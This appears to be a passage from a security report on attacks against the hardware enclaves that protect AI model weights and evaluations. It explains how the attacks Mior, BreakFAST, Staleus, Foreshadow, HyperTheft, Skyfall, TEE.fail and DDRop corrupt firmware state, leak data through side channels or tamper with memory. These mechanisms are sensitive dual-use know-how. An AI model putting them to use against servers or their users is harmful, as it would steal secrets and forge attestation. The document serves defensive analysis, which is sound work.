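The same research group later corrupted the routing again in *Mior* (2026), this time by sending the co-processor's reads and writes to a device that the attacker controls. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the team believes the co-processor reads values back to check them, so it chose a graphics card that could return the expected values. Start-up finished without errors, but part of the real table stayed blank, including the entry that protects the table itself.

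The team then switched on debugging and used the co-processor's own commands to read and write a virtual machine's memory, succeeding in all 1,000 attempts. In another test, they made a malicious virtual machine's attestation reports describe a harmless one. Both attacks worked with ciphertext hiding on, an optional feature that stops the hypervisor from reading even the encrypted contents of memory. The feature does not help against Mior's debugging attack because the co-processor decrypts the data for the attacker.

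The researchers ran Mior on one Zen 5 chip, an EPYC 9135. They consider Zen 3 and Zen 4 potentially affected, but had no set-up that let them change the BIOS for those chips. The attack needs control of the hypervisor and the BIOS, plus a device such as a graphics card. Mior is a separate flaw from Fabricked, and the team says the fix for Fabricked is unrelated to it. AMD dates its new co-processor firmware to 12 August 2026 and planned to give server makers the wider platform update in December.

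### Attacks that leave the table intact

A flawless start-up would not have stopped BreakFAST or Staleus, which work on a running server with a valid table.

BreakFAST (2026) is a confused deputy attack, in which a less privileged party tricks a more privileged component into acting for it. Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde trace it to three causes in *BREAKFAST*. The co-processor uses its highest privilege even for routine requests from the hypervisor. The hypervisor can move the control registers of other parts of the chip to addresses that overlap with main memory. The fabric then delivers the co-processor's memory writes to those registers. A hypervisor can therefore change the chip's protected settings by requesting what looks like an ordinary memory write.

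The researchers used this power to switch off the ownership check that applies to devices. A graphics card under their control could then read and overwrite enclave memory, including the metadata page. The attack needs control of the hypervisor and such a device, but no change to the motherboard firmware. The attack worked on Zen 4 and Zen 5. The team switched on debugging in all 100,000 trials, taking 3.2 milliseconds on average, and forged attestation every time. An attacker can restore the original metadata afterwards to hide the change.

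In its May 2026 bulletin, AMD (2026) attributes the flaw to a missing lock on certain registers and provides fixes through platform firmware. AMD warns that an attacker might also run their own code on the security co-processor, which the researchers did not demonstrate. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* covers other flaws that could also let an attacker run code there. Exploiting them requires physical access, which AMD excludes from its threat model, but the company issued fixes as an extra precaution.

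In *STALEUS* (2026), Schlüter and Shinde found that the hypervisor could, without redirecting any traffic, change a setting on the bridge between the co-processor and the fabric so that the co-processor ignored data in the main cores' caches. They put old metadata with debugging switched on into a cache and handed the page to the co-processor, which wrote new metadata to main memory. The cached data then overwrote the new metadata. The ownership table was still correct, but the page it protected now held forged metadata.

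This attack needs only control of the hypervisor. It worked every time on Zen 5, and the researchers also found Zen 4 vulnerable, but changing the equivalent setting on Zen 3 had no effect. They used it to read and write enclave memory, inject code and discard data that a virtual machine had just written. By discarding newly generated random numbers, they could weaken the secrets that encryption software makes from them. AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* acknowledges that the technique could undermine the integrity of a virtual machine. Schlüter and Shinde say AMD needs to fix the problem with firmware that keeps the co-processor's view of memory consistent with the caches.

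| Attack | What the attacker corrupts | When | Access needed besides the hypervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMPocalypse | The ownership table | Start-up | None |
| Fabricked | The ownership table | Start-up | Motherboard firmware |
| Mior | The ownership table | Start-up | Motherboard firmware and a device |
| BreakFAST | The check on devices' memory access | While running | A device |
| Staleus | A virtual machine's metadata | While running | None |

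The entries in the last column affect who could carry out each attack. An outsider who breaks into the host's software, or a single rogue administrator, might manage RMPocalypse or Staleus, and also BreakFAST if the server has a suitable graphics card. Fabricked and Mior also require someone to install altered motherboard firmware. This is a much bigger obstacle for an intruder than for the cloud operator, whom the enclave is supposed to shut out.

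### A flaw in the signature check on microcode

In these five attacks, AMD's signatures worked as intended, and the co-processor ran genuine firmware. CVE-2024-56161, which AMD disclosed in February 2025, was a flaw in the signature check. AMD issues microcode patches to repair processors after sale, and the processor is supposed to reject any patch that AMD has not signed. Researchers at Google found that they could make their own patches that the processor accepted.

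A digital signature normally covers a short hash of the data, so the hash function must make it impractical to find two inputs with the same hash. AMD used AES-CMAC, which offers no such protection against someone who knows its key. Every processor needed the key to check patches, so extracting it from one chip could expose it for many. AMD had also used an example key from a public US government standard. The Google team could therefore construct a false signing key and a malicious patch that both passed the check.

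As a harmless demonstration, the team changed the processor's random-number instruction so that it always returned four. An attacker needed administrator control of the host, which a cloud operator has. AMD warned that confidential virtual machines could lose both confidentiality and integrity. It replaced the weak function through a microcode update and also updated the co-processor's firmware so that the new check is in place before the main cores can load a malicious patch. A remote party can use attestation to check whether a machine has the fix.

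A vendor needs an update mechanism to repair flaws like those in the ownership table. Anyone who defeats that mechanism can change the processor behaviour that the enclave's protections rely on. Microcode patches disappear when the machine loses power, so an attacker could load one for a single session and leave little trace.

### Whether shared firmware protects a single customer

One argument for trusting vendor firmware is that every customer runs the same code. To spy on one AI developer, AMD would have to put a backdoor into the firmware of every cloud, where outside researchers might find it. This argument has some force, because motherboard makers ship AMD's signed firmware in their own firmware images, and researchers have tools to extract and compare copies. A vendor caught planting a backdoor would also lose the trust of all its customers.

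But an attacker can still target a single server when every server runs the same firmware. In the five ETH attacks, the attacker left AMD's firmware unchanged and corrupted settings or data that it relied on, and could choose when to do so. Shared firmware even helps this kind of attacker, who can buy the same processor, develop the attack in private and expect it to work on the target. The ETH team used motherboards that let owners install their own firmware.

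The developer also cannot be sure that the code is the same on every machine, because a vendor can sign a special version as easily as the standard one. AMD's attestation report identifies the co-processor's firmware by version number, so a special version with the standard number would look the same to the developer. Intel's reports include a hash of the TDX module, which customers can compare, but only a security version for the microcode. Until CVE-2024-56161 was patched, a host's administrator could also load different microcode on one machine without AMD's help.

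Shared firmware makes it riskier for a vendor to hide a backdoor in its standard release. It gives little protection against an operator who exploits an accidental flaw, as in all five ETH attacks.

### How many flaws remain

The five attacks had different root causes, although Fabricked and Mior both corrupted the routing. One university group kept finding new kinds of mistakes for about a year, so the attacks don't suggest that few remain. AMD's February 2026 bulletin (AMD, 2026) lists another flaw in the same mechanism, which let a privileged attacker write to the ownership table during start-up. stack.watch's *Missing RMP Init Checks Allow Local Admin to Corrupt Guest Memory Integrity* (2026) describes a further flaw, in which missing checks could cause the system to misidentify device memory.

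Many control registers also remain to be searched. Schlüter and Shinde scanned the internal network that holds them and found about 7.4 million that appeared active on Zen 3, 10.2 million on Zen 4 and 8.6 million on Zen 5. Most of these probably have nothing to do with security, but AMD documents few of them, and accessing the wrong one can crash the machine. The researchers estimate that if every access caused a crash and a five-minute restart, scanning one of the network's 4,096 blocks would take two and a half years, or 80 years if each bit were tested separately.

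The team found four more registers that a hypervisor can change and that affect where the co-processor's memory traffic goes. Changing them made the co-processor time out, so the team has no working attack. It believes someone who knows the platform better might be able to build one. AMD's engineers have that knowledge, and so would anyone who stole the company's internal documents.

AMD could block many of these routes with broader repairs. Fixing one register would still leave untrusted software in control of settings the co-processor depends on. Giersfeld and colleagues propose that the co-processor drop its highest privilege for routine requests and that the fabric never send the co-processor's memory traffic to devices. They cannot tell from outside whether some of these changes would require new hardware.

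Researchers have not published a comparable series of attacks on Intel's TDX. Google's Project Zero looked at the threat from malicious motherboard firmware and found no weaknesses, which is some evidence in Intel's favour, but it also complained about missing specifications and source code. Schlüter and colleagues could not feasibly analyse Intel's chips because the mechanism that checks the platform's settings is proprietary and undocumented. They turned to AMD partly because it had published more code, so comparing the two companies by their number of known flaws would penalise AMD for its openness.

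A developer who places valuable weights on an AMD server should require the latest firmware and still assume that a capable operator could find another way in. Vendors have to tell cloud operators about a flaw before telling the operators' customers, so that the operators can install the fix, but Schlüter and colleagues point out that these operators may be the attackers. AMD had released its server fixes for Fabricked by mid-December 2025, but the public did not learn of the flaw until April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. During those four months, an operator could have compared the old and new firmware to look for the flaw, while its customers had no public warning to check for the update.

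## Side-channel and transient-execution attacks on processor enclaves

An attacker can learn an enclave's secrets from how the enclave uses the processor, without compromising its firmware, ownership table or encryption. Data is unencrypted inside the chip, where the enclave shares caches, predictors and power controls with the host's software.

In the running example, the cloud operator already stores the encrypted weights, so a side channel that leaks only the decryption key would be enough to steal them. The key is typically 32 bytes long, while frontier weights can fill hundreds of gigabytes, which makes them hard to steal directly through a faint signal.

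### What an enclave shares with its host

Reading from the processor's nearest cache takes a few cycles and reading from main memory takes hundreds, so a program that times its own reads can tell which one its data came from. In an attack called Prime+Probe, the attacker fills part of a cache with their own data, lets the enclave run, and then times reading that data back. A slow read means the enclave pushed the data out by using an address that maps to the same part of the cache. The attacker sees which addresses the enclave used but not what they contained. That still reveals a secret if the secret determines the address, as when a program uses part of a key to look up an entry in a table. *CacheWarp* (2024) notes that AMD acknowledges such attacks are possible against every version of its enclave technology.

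A processor uses predictors to start early on the instructions a program is likely to run next. Predictors rely on a history of recent behaviour, which programs on the same core can share. A hostile program can use this history to work out what the enclave did, or can train the predictor to make wrong predictions while the enclave runs. Power controls pose a different kind of risk, because the host's software can change the processor's voltage and frequency, and too low a voltage causes errors in the enclave's calculations.

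A malicious hypervisor can carry out these attacks more effectively than another customer on the same server could. It chooses which core the enclave runs on and can interrupt the enclave after almost every instruction, so it can take a separate measurement at each step. The security blog Unmitigated Risk lists TDXdown, an attack that did this to Intel's TDX. The tool SEV-Step does the same on AMD's chips.

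Programmers protect encryption software from these attacks with constant-time code, which performs the same operations and uses the same memory addresses whatever the key is. Neural networks come close to this by default, because most of them multiply the same matrices in the same order for every input. *HyperTheft* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) cites this as the reason people believed that enclaves kept weights safe from side channels.

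The steps around the matrix multiplication are less regular. Some activation functions, the simple operations applied between layers, read memory addresses that depend on their input. Researchers used this to recover all the first-layer weights of a network inside SGX, with an average error below 1 per cent. The attack needed 20 queries per input for each weight, so it would be slow on a large model, and it would not recover the later layers. Another team found that Intel's built-in matrix unit can reveal how many of a model's weights are zero.

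An evaluator's test questions are more exposed than the weights. Before a language model can process text, a tokenizer splits it into short pieces and looks each one up. TDXRay reconstructed users' prompts word for word, without breaking any encryption, by monitoring which parts of the cache the tokenizer used inside a TDX virtual machine.

### How Foreshadow read an enclave's memory

Transient-execution attacks go further by revealing the data itself. To save time, a processor runs instructions before determining whether they should run, and discards the results if they should not have. The discarded work still changes the contents of the cache.

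Early in 2018, the Meltdown attack used this behaviour to read the operating system kernel's memory. Intel's SGX seemed immune, as Schneier recalls in *Speculation Attack Against Intel's SGX*. A forbidden read of enclave memory normally returned a dummy value instead of the error that Meltdown relied on. Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues found a way around this, which they reported to Intel in January 2018 and described in *Foreshadow* (2018).

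The attack relies on the operating system's control of the page tables, which translate a program's addresses into locations in physical memory. A malicious operating system marks one of the enclave's pages as absent, and an ordinary program then tries to read that page. The processor should stop when the translation fails, but Van Bulck and colleagues explain that it searches its nearest cache, L1, while the address check is still under way. If the enclave's data is in L1, where it is unencrypted, the processor passes it to the program's next instructions before abandoning the read.

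The attacker's next instructions use the stolen byte to choose one of 256 entries in the attacker's own array, and they read that entry. The processor then discards the results, so the byte never appears in any register the attacker can inspect, but the chosen entry stays in the cache. The attacker times a read of each entry. Only the cached entry is fast to read, and its position in the array gives the value of the byte. Repeating this for other addresses reveals the enclave's entire memory, even if the enclave's software has no bugs.

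### Why the attestation keys mattered more than one enclave

Foreshadow could also read Intel's quoting enclave, which holds the key that signs attestation reports. An attacker who stole that key could sign reports for enclaves that did not exist, so the harm extended beyond one customer's secrets on one machine.

Intel's privacy design made the damage worse. At the time, its attestation signatures proved that a genuine Intel processor had signed a report but did not reveal which one, so a remote party could not identify and block the compromised machine behind a forged report. In a passage quoted in Decipher's *What IT Needs to Know About Foreshadow*, the researchers warned that a single compromised machine was enough to erode trust in all of SGX.

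Intel issued microcode that clears the L1 cache when the processor leaves an enclave, and renewed the attestation keys of patched machines. This did not fully fix the flaw, because many Intel cores support hyperthreading, in which one core acts as two logical cores that run separate programs but share an L1 cache. Cyberus Technology's *L1 Terminal Fault Vulnerability* points out that one logical core can undo the clearing done by the other. Intel's attestation service therefore began to flag machines with hyperthreading switched on. Intel fixed the flaw in hardware in new server chips, starting with the Cascade Lake generation.

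The same flaw also affected ordinary virtual machines, because it can expose any data in the L1 cache, regardless of who owns it. Years later, researchers combined it with another speculative technique and stole a web server's private key from another virtual machine on Google's cloud. On Amazon's cloud they obtained only harmless data, because Amazon's hypervisor does not keep customers' sensitive data within reach. Both companies said their monitoring had not detected the attacks. Developers therefore cannot count on being alerted if someone uses a side channel against their enclave.

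### The record of SGX after Foreshadow

Five more attacks on SGX show how varied the causes were.

| Attack | Year | Type of fault | Cause | Data obtained | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreshadow | 2018 | Speculative | The processor used data from the L1 cache before the address check had finished | An enclave's whole memory; attestation keys | Microcode that clears the cache; new attestation keys; redesigned chips |
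| Plundervolt | 2019 | Voltage | Host software could lower the voltage until calculations went wrong | AES and RSA encryption keys | Updates that lock the voltage control |
| LVI | 2020 | Speculative | The enclave briefly computed with values the attacker had left in internal buffers | Secrets handled by the enclave's own code, including an AES key | Enclave software recompiled with barriers; redesigned chips |
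| SGAxe | 2020 | Speculative | Data pushed out of the L1 cache passed through a buffer that leaked | Attestation keys | Microcode; new attestation keys |
| ÆPIC Leak | 2022 | Architectural | Certain reads from the interrupt controller returned old data | AES and RSA keys; a key protecting stored attestation credentials | Microcode; updated SGX software |
| Downfall | 2023 | Speculative | An instruction that collects scattered values used leftover data | Recent contents of vector registers, including encryption keys | Microcode, which slows some programs; redesigned chips |

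In a speculative attack, the processor's official results are all correct, and the attacker has to infer the secret from timing. SGAxe, like Foreshadow, extracted attestation keys. It worked on machines with all the available updates, so Intel had to renew its keys again. Downfall is more relevant to AI because it leaks data from vector registers, which hold several numbers at once. Programs that run neural networks on a processor use these registers heavily, so weights pass through them as well as keys.

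In load value injection (LVI), the attacker planted a false value for the enclave to pick up, rather than reading data the enclave had left behind. The enclave's instructions briefly used that value and left a trace of a secret in the cache. Software could prevent this by waiting after almost every read from memory, but this made enclave programs 2 to 19 times slower in the researchers' prototypes.

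Plundervolt made an Intel enclave compute wrong answers by lowering the processor's voltage just enough that an occasional multiplication or encryption step failed while the rest of the machine kept running. With some encryption methods, an attacker can work out the secret key from one faulty output. Neither memory encryption nor constant-time code prevents this, but Intel could remove the cause by blocking one voltage control that few customers needed in a data centre.

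ÆPIC Leak exploited an architectural fault, meaning that the processor returned the wrong data as the result of an instruction, so the attacker did not need to measure timing or cope with noise. The fault was in the interrupt controller, which passes signals from devices to the processor. Reading controller addresses that had no defined use returned old data that had recently moved between the caches, including enclave data. The attack did not rely on speculative execution, so the defences developed since Foreshadow did not help.

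Attacks on SGX continued after Downfall. In March 2026, according to Unmitigated Risk, a researcher named Ermolov extracted an SGX root key from an Intel Gemini Lake chip, a low-power model not used in AI servers. The key is stored in the chip's fuses, so Intel cannot replace it with an update.

### When unchanged data looks unchanged

All these attacks went around memory encryption. A ciphertext side channel uses the encrypted data itself, without decrypting any of it.

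Yuan and colleagues explain that the main server enclaves use deterministic encryption because processors need to read any part of memory at any moment, and storing a fresh random number with every encrypted block would take up space and time. To store a value *v* at address *a*, the hardware computes a mask *m* = *T*(*a*) from the address and stores the ciphertext *c* = *P*(*v* ⊕ *m*) ⊕ *m*, where *P* is the encryption function and ⊕ combines two values bit by bit. The mask makes the same value look different at different addresses, but if a program writes the same value to the same address twice, the two ciphertexts are identical.

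An observer can therefore tell whether a value changed. Suppose an encryption program copies the bits of its private key, one at a time, to the same memory address. The ciphertext stays the same when two neighbouring bits are equal and changes when they differ. The pattern of changes narrows the key to two possibilities, one starting with 0 and the other with 1. Constant-time code does not prevent this, because the program already makes the same sequence of writes to the same address for every key, and only the values written differ.

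The attacker must see the ciphertext, which a hypervisor can do on AMD's machines unless ciphertext hiding is on. Intel's TDX hides the ciphertext from software, but its encryption is deterministic, like AMD's, so a device on the memory bus can collect the same patterns.

Other manufacturers have had trouble with memory encryption. *Shadows in Cipher Spaces*, by Peng, Li and Zhang, analyses CSV, the enclave technology of the Chinese processor company Hygon, and studies attacks on masks that repeat. If two addresses share a mask, an observer can compare values between them as well as over time.

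### What HyperTheft recovered from a neural network

HyperTheft applied this side channel to AI models. It could not use the method that works on keys, because a network's weights are already in memory when it starts running. The changes an attacker can see come from intermediate results, which reveal the weights only partly and indirectly. Earlier work had also shown that between one and five wrong values among about 10 million can make a network useless, so an attacker who recovered almost every weight exactly might still not have a working model.

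They decided to produce different weights that do the same job. As a small test, they trained 40,000 copies of a two-layer network on a simple logic problem and found that very different sets of weights could solve it equally well.

The attack uses a hyper-network, a neural network that outputs the weights of another network. To train it in advance, the attacker takes data of the same general kind as the target's, such as natural images, but with different categories. The attacker splits this data into many yes-or-no tasks, trains a network on each, and records the ciphertext changes as each network runs. From these examples, the hyper-network learns to turn a record of ciphertext changes into weights for a substitute network that performs the same task. The attacker then records the ciphertext changes as the real target runs. One run is enough for a yes-or-no classifier or a model that predicts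 a number. A classifier with more categories takes at least one run per category and yields a separate substitute for each.

Yuan and colleagues generated more than 8,000 sets of substitute weights, which reached between 77 and 97 per cent accuracy on test data. Guessing would score about 50 per cent on a balanced yes-or-no task. The targets included ResNet, a common design for image recognition, and Transformer models. The data included everyday photographs and chest X-rays. The attack worked on several versions of PyTorch, the most widely used AI framework, and on models compiled into standalone programs. The substitutes also made it easier to infer which data the target had been trained on and to find which of its bits to flip to ruin it.

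The attacker needs to know only what type of input the model takes and whether it predicts categories or numbers. They do not need to know its structure, send it queries or have examples of its training data. They do need extensive access, because they must record the ciphertext of the model's memory writes throughout a run, and the model must be running in memory that uses deterministic encryption. The researchers used existing tools to record the ciphertext and concentrated on analysing it.

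HyperTheft produced working substitutes for models with narrow tasks and, typically, millions of weights, but it did not copy the original weights. Unmitigated Risk's timeline lists it as extracting model weights, which makes it sound more threatening to a frontier developer than it is. A large language model has many thousands of times more weights than those models, and it chooses each piece of text from a vocabulary of tens of thousands of entries or more. A separate yes-or-no network for every entry would not reproduce its abilities. Frontier models also run mostly on graphics processors, which have separate memory and protections.

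HyperTheft disproved the belief that a network's regular computation keeps its weights from leaking. An evaluator who tests a small specialised model on an AMD processor should ask for ciphertext hiding. For a frontier model, theft of the decryption key is still the better-established threat, because researchers have repeatedly recovered keys from ciphertext patterns.

### Skyfall and the flaws it built on

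In November 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich and Google published Skyfall, a transient-execution attack that takes data from AMD's confidential virtual machines. It builds on transient scheduler attacks, a group of flaws that AMD disclosed in July 2025 and had already issued updates for.

The L1 cache is divided into sets, and each set has several slots that might hold the data the processor needs. Checking every slot would take time, so AMD's processors predict the right one from a short hash of the address. Two addresses can have the same hash, so the prediction may point to a slot with someone else's data in it. The processor then compares the full addresses and corrects the mistake, but by then the wrong data may have affected the timing of other instructions.

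Earlier attacks used hashes of virtual addresses, which are the addresses ordinary programs use. *SKYFALL* showed that AMD's processors also compute these hashes for physical addresses and for the processor's internal memory. An attacker can therefore choose a virtual address whose hash matches the hash for data they have no permission to read. This technique got past AMD's earlier fixes.

The attack also requires the enclave's data to be in the cache. According to The Hacker News, the team deliberately made a virtual machine fail to start. The processor cached part of the machine's saved state before the start failed, then skipped the usual clean-up, so the hypervisor could read what was left. The team recovered saved register values and, from a test machine, a disk-encryption key. Skyfall requires control of the hypervisor but no altered motherboard firmware, extra device or physical access,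 so an intruder who took over the host's software could use it.

The theft of the disk key was partly staged, because the researchers had changed the test machine's kernel to pause when the key was in the registers. They say a real attacker could use SEV-Step to advance an unmodified machine until the key appeared. That seems plausible, since SEV-Step already exists, but it would be harder than the attack they carried out. Skyfall can read only some of a virtual machine's memory, and unlike Mior it does not change memory or forge attestation reports.

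These limits do little to protect a developer whose enclave has to decrypt a large file of weights, because the key passes through the registers repeatedly during decryption, giving an attacker many chances to capture it. AMD's microcode update against Skyfall is dated 12 August 2026, and AMD planned to give server makers the accompanying platform firmware in November. A customer should not assume that a server has the complete fix until its maker and operator have both acted.

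That month, AMD also corrected its earlier statement that Zen 5 processors were not vulnerable to two of the underlying flaws. The Hacker News' *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (2026) reports that AMD now lists Zen 5 as affected by both, and by a new third flaw. Google rated the issue medium severity, and neither company reported any real attacks. Even so, a customer who had chosen Zen 5 to avoid the first two flaws would have relied on a wrong assurance from AMD.

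### Whether the record should reassure anyone

Van Bulck and colleagues held in 2018 that SGX was an early design that improved under scrutiny. In a passage quoted by Anjuna, which sells SGX software, they called Foreshadow an implementation bug that did not undermine the architecture of enclaves. Later events partly support them. Intel's TDX servers use processors that have neither the Foreshadow nor the Downfall flaw. AMD added ciphertext hiding after researchers showed what visible ciphertext reveals. According to 快科技's *AMD Zen 6传来好消息！彻底不受VMScape漏洞影响* (2026), AMD's upcoming Zen 6 processors separate the branch predictions of different programs in hardware and are immune to VMScape, a leak between virtual machines and their hosts that affected every earlier Zen generation.

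The opposing view is that fast processors with shared parts will keep leaking. Unmitigated Risk argues that the attacks on SGX arose because Intel designed it to protect films and similar content on a single-user desktop computer, and cloud companies then put it on servers shared by many customers.

This explanation is only partly convincing. Someone trying to copy a film on their own computer controls the operating system and can run any program beside the enclave. Foreshadow required nothing more, so SGX failed against the attacker it was built to stop. The move to the cloud mainly raised the value of what the attacker could steal. The blog is more convincing when it points out that AMD's and Intel's newer designs, which were made for the cloud, still share caches, memory buses and power delivery with the host.

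The dates also favour the more pessimistic view. Downfall came five years after Foreshadow, when Intel's engineers and many outside researchers had long been looking for such leaks. Skyfall exploited gaps in fixes that were about a year old. In September 2026, researchers disclosed another variant of Spectre, a family of attacks on predictors first published in 2018. Kovacs (2026), in *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks*, reports that it affects Intel, AMD and Arm processors, although it targets browsers, language runtimes and operating system kernels, not enclaves.

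Each repair has closed a particular path but kept the speculation and sharing that make processors fast. A developer should therefore expect someone to find another leak within the working life of any server it rents, even if the server has no known flaws on the day of the evaluation. The growing list of attacks does not by itself prove that processors are getting worse, since more people are looking for flaws and their tools have improved. The newer attacks may even be weaker. Foreshadow could read an enclave's whole memory, while Skyfall can read registers and some memory.

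### What carries over to confidential virtual machines

Most of the SGX flaws do not affect current confidential virtual machines, but a new leak in SGX could still expose the key that signs TDX's attestation reports. AMD's attestation does not depend on SGX.

Confidential virtual machines have the same exposure as SGX enclaves to attacks through shared caches and predictors, and the hypervisor can still interrupt them. They may offer more to observe than an SGX enclave, because they contain a whole operating system and ordinary applications. Little of that software is written as constant-time code, as the tokenizer attack showed. Voltage attacks appear to carry over least, since a vendor can lock the controls they depend on.

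Attackers can also cause errors in a confidential virtual machine without changing the voltage. *CacheWarp* used software to interfere with memory writes in AMD's virtual machines, leaving memory inconsistent so that a machine could keep using an old value. *StackWarp* (Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, 2026) manipulated the stack pointer, the register that holds the location of a program's temporary data. According to Unmitigated Risk, the flaw affects every generation from Zen 1 to Zen 5. An attacker who exploits it may be able to make a program skip a password check or return to the wrong instruction. Such errors threaten the evaluation's scores as well as the secrecy of the weights.

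The parties to an evaluation can reduce these risks without waiting for new chips. They can rent whole servers, which keeps other customers off the processor, and require the operator to switch off the feature that runs two programs on one core. The evaluation program can erase the decryption key as soon as it has loaded the weights, and the evaluator can insist on a tokenizer that uses the same addresses for every prompt. But a rented server still runs the operator's hypervisor, and an attacker needs only the hypervisor to carry out Skyfall.

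## Attacks by someone with physical access to the server

The company that runs the hypervisor usually also controls physical access to the server. Its staff can open the server and alter a memory module, or fit a memory interposer, a small circuit board that carries traffic between the processor and the module. From December 2024 to September 2026, researchers published five attacks that begin with one of these steps, using equipment that cost between about $10 and $1,000. All five exploit a compromise that chip vendors made so that enclaves could protect large memories.

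### Why enclaves gave up freshness

The original SGX, which Intel built for personal computers, kept a version number for every 64-byte block of protected memory and changed it with each write. *Secure Scattered Memory* (2024) gives the encryption as

*C* = *P* ⊕ AES(*a* ‖ *n*)

where *P* is the data, *a* its address, *n* the version number and *C* the ciphertext. Because *n* changes every time, writing the same value twice to the same address produces two unrelated ciphertexts, and an observer learns nothing by comparing them.

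Each block also had an authentication code, a checksum that nobody can compute without the key. The code reveals altered data but not a replay, in which an attacker restores an old block along with its old version number and code. To detect replays, SGX linked the version numbers in a tree of further checks and kept the top of the tree inside the processor, so an outdated version number no longer matched the tree.

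This protection is hard to scale to large memories. A 64-bit version number for every 64-byte block takes up an eighth as much space as the data, so a terabyte of memory would need 128 gigabytes for version numbers alone. The processor may also have to check several levels of the tree for a single read. The original SGX could encrypt at most 512 megabytes (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, *TEE.fail*, 2025), and a frontier model's weights can be about a thousand times larger.

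Intel brought SGX to servers in 2021 and raised the limit on protected memory to a terabyte by switching to encryption that depends only on the key, the address and the data. *SecScale* (2024) describes this encryption as faster and easier to scale but without protection against replay. Other vendors chose similar encryption. Of five enclave designs from Intel, AMD and Arm compared in *BadRAM* (De Meulemeester, Wilke and colleagues, 2025), only the original SGX guarantees protection against replay.

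Dropping the version numbers left server enclaves open to both replay attacks and the ciphertext side channel that HyperTheft used. AMD and Intel processors check each memory access, which prevents the host's software from exploiting either weakness, but these checks do not cover the wires and memory chips outside the processor.

### BadRAM and Battering RAM

Every memory module has a small chip that stores its specifications, which the server reads at start-up. The BadRAM attack changes the stored capacity so that the module appears to have twice its real capacity, as *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) explains. The processor then has two addresses for the same physical location. Its access checks apply to addresses, so a hypervisor that cannot access an enclave's page through one address can reach the same data through the other. The attacker gets only ciphertext this way, but can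 save it and write it back later.

De Meulemeester and Wilke's team used this to break SEV-SNP's attestation. The equipment cost about $10, and the attacker needed access to the memory module only once. According to *When Memory Lies*, a talk on the attack, the technique works on common modules of DDR4 and DDR5, the two latest generations of server memory.

Intel had already prepared for aliases. Intel's *Supporting Intel(r) SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (2025) describes them as the largest remaining concern in moving SGX to the new encryption, because an attacker who could replay memory through a second address could inject code into an enclave. Intel's servers therefore check for aliases at start-up. They also store an ownership mark for enclave memory in spare bits that normally help correct errors. AMD added its own start-up check after BadRAM.

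A search for aliases at start-up finds only those that exist at that moment. Battering RAM, published in September 2025 by several of the same researchers, uses an interposer that behaves normally during start-up and creates aliases once the server is running. KU Leuven, the Belgian university where part of the team works, said the device cost less than 50 euros and that the team had extracted sensitive information from protected servers. The attack worked against both SGX and SEV-SNP, but only on DDR4 memory. SecurityWeek reported that the researchers thought a more advanced interposer might also work on DDR5, since nobody had fixed the underlying problem.

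### How WireTap and TEE.fail stole keys

Battering RAM's interposer is active, so it changes what the memory does, while a passive interposer only records traffic. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2020) had shown that someone recording an enclave's memory traffic could learn which addresses the enclave used, because the memory bus carries addresses unencrypted. Defenders of enclaves could argue that such equipment was expensive, since earlier work had put its price at around $170,000.

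Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University brought the cost of such an attack down to less than $1,000 by using second-hand electronics. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* describes how they extracted an SGX attestation key from an Intel server with DDR4 memory. In October 2025, researchers at the same universities extended the method to DDR5 in TEE.fail. Intel says TEE.fail applies to its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6.

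The TEE.fail interposer can record only one of a server's memory channels. The attacker therefore also needs control of the host's operating system, to place the data they want on that channel and to synchronize the enclave with the recording equipment.

The team then looked for a point where a program's memory traffic depends on a key. The signature scheme Intel uses for attestation needs a fresh secret number for each signature. To save time, the signing program fills a table with precomputed values and picks one for each small group of bits in the secret number. Memory encryption turns each value into a ciphertext that the observer can recognise if it appears again. The observer records the ciphertexts as the program fills the table, then matches each value the program picks against them. The team needed to observe only one signature to recover the secret number this way, and anyone who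 knows that number can calculate the private key from the finished signature.

Chuang and colleagues used the method to extract the provisioning key that certifies a machine's attestation keys. That key let them create their own attestation keys and sign TDX or SGX reports on any computer, for software running without any protection. The machine they extracted it from had every available update, and Intel's attestation rated it fully trusted. A developer who requires the latest firmware would therefore have accepted the forged reports.

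The team also tried the attack on AI software that uses NVIDIA's graphics processors (GPUs). They targeted two applications built with dstack, a toolkit that runs ordinary programs inside TDX. One hosted notebooks for running code, and the other was a front end for a language model. The team presented a forged TDX report together with a genuine NVIDIA report from a different computer, so they did not have to break NVIDIA's keys. Both applications passed NVIDIA's attestation while running with no enclave. The TDX report was supposed to show that the GPU belonged to a protected machine, and the NVIDIA report could not show this on its own.

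On AMD's Zen 5 servers, the researchers extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, inside a confidential virtual machine. In a statement in The Hacker News (2025), the team said this was the first key extraction from SEV-SNP with ciphertext hiding switched on. That feature restricts only the hypervisor, so the same ciphertext still travels along the bus. OpenSSL's constant-time signing code didn't protect the keys either. The AMD result is narrower than the Intel one because a key from OpenSSL exposes one program's secrets and can't be used to forge attestation reports.

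### DDRop makes writes disappear

The second-hand recording equipment used in TEE.fail could not keep up with DDR5, so the attacker had to slow the memory down, which an attentive customer might notice. DDR5 also uses a new command format that defeats Battering RAM's method of creating aliases. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) overcame both obstacles with a board that runs at full DDR5 speed. Its parts cost $159 when bought for ten boards, excluding labour and research, and an attacker can install it in minutes.

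DDRop exploits the way memory modules handle errors. A module that receives a garbled command ignores it and alerts the processor. The attacker's interposer garbles a write command and blocks the alert, so the old data stays in place and the processor continues as if the write had succeeded. The attack does not break the encryption or rely on a bug in the victim's software. It does require control of the host's software, which the standard threat model for enclaves already assumes the attacker has.

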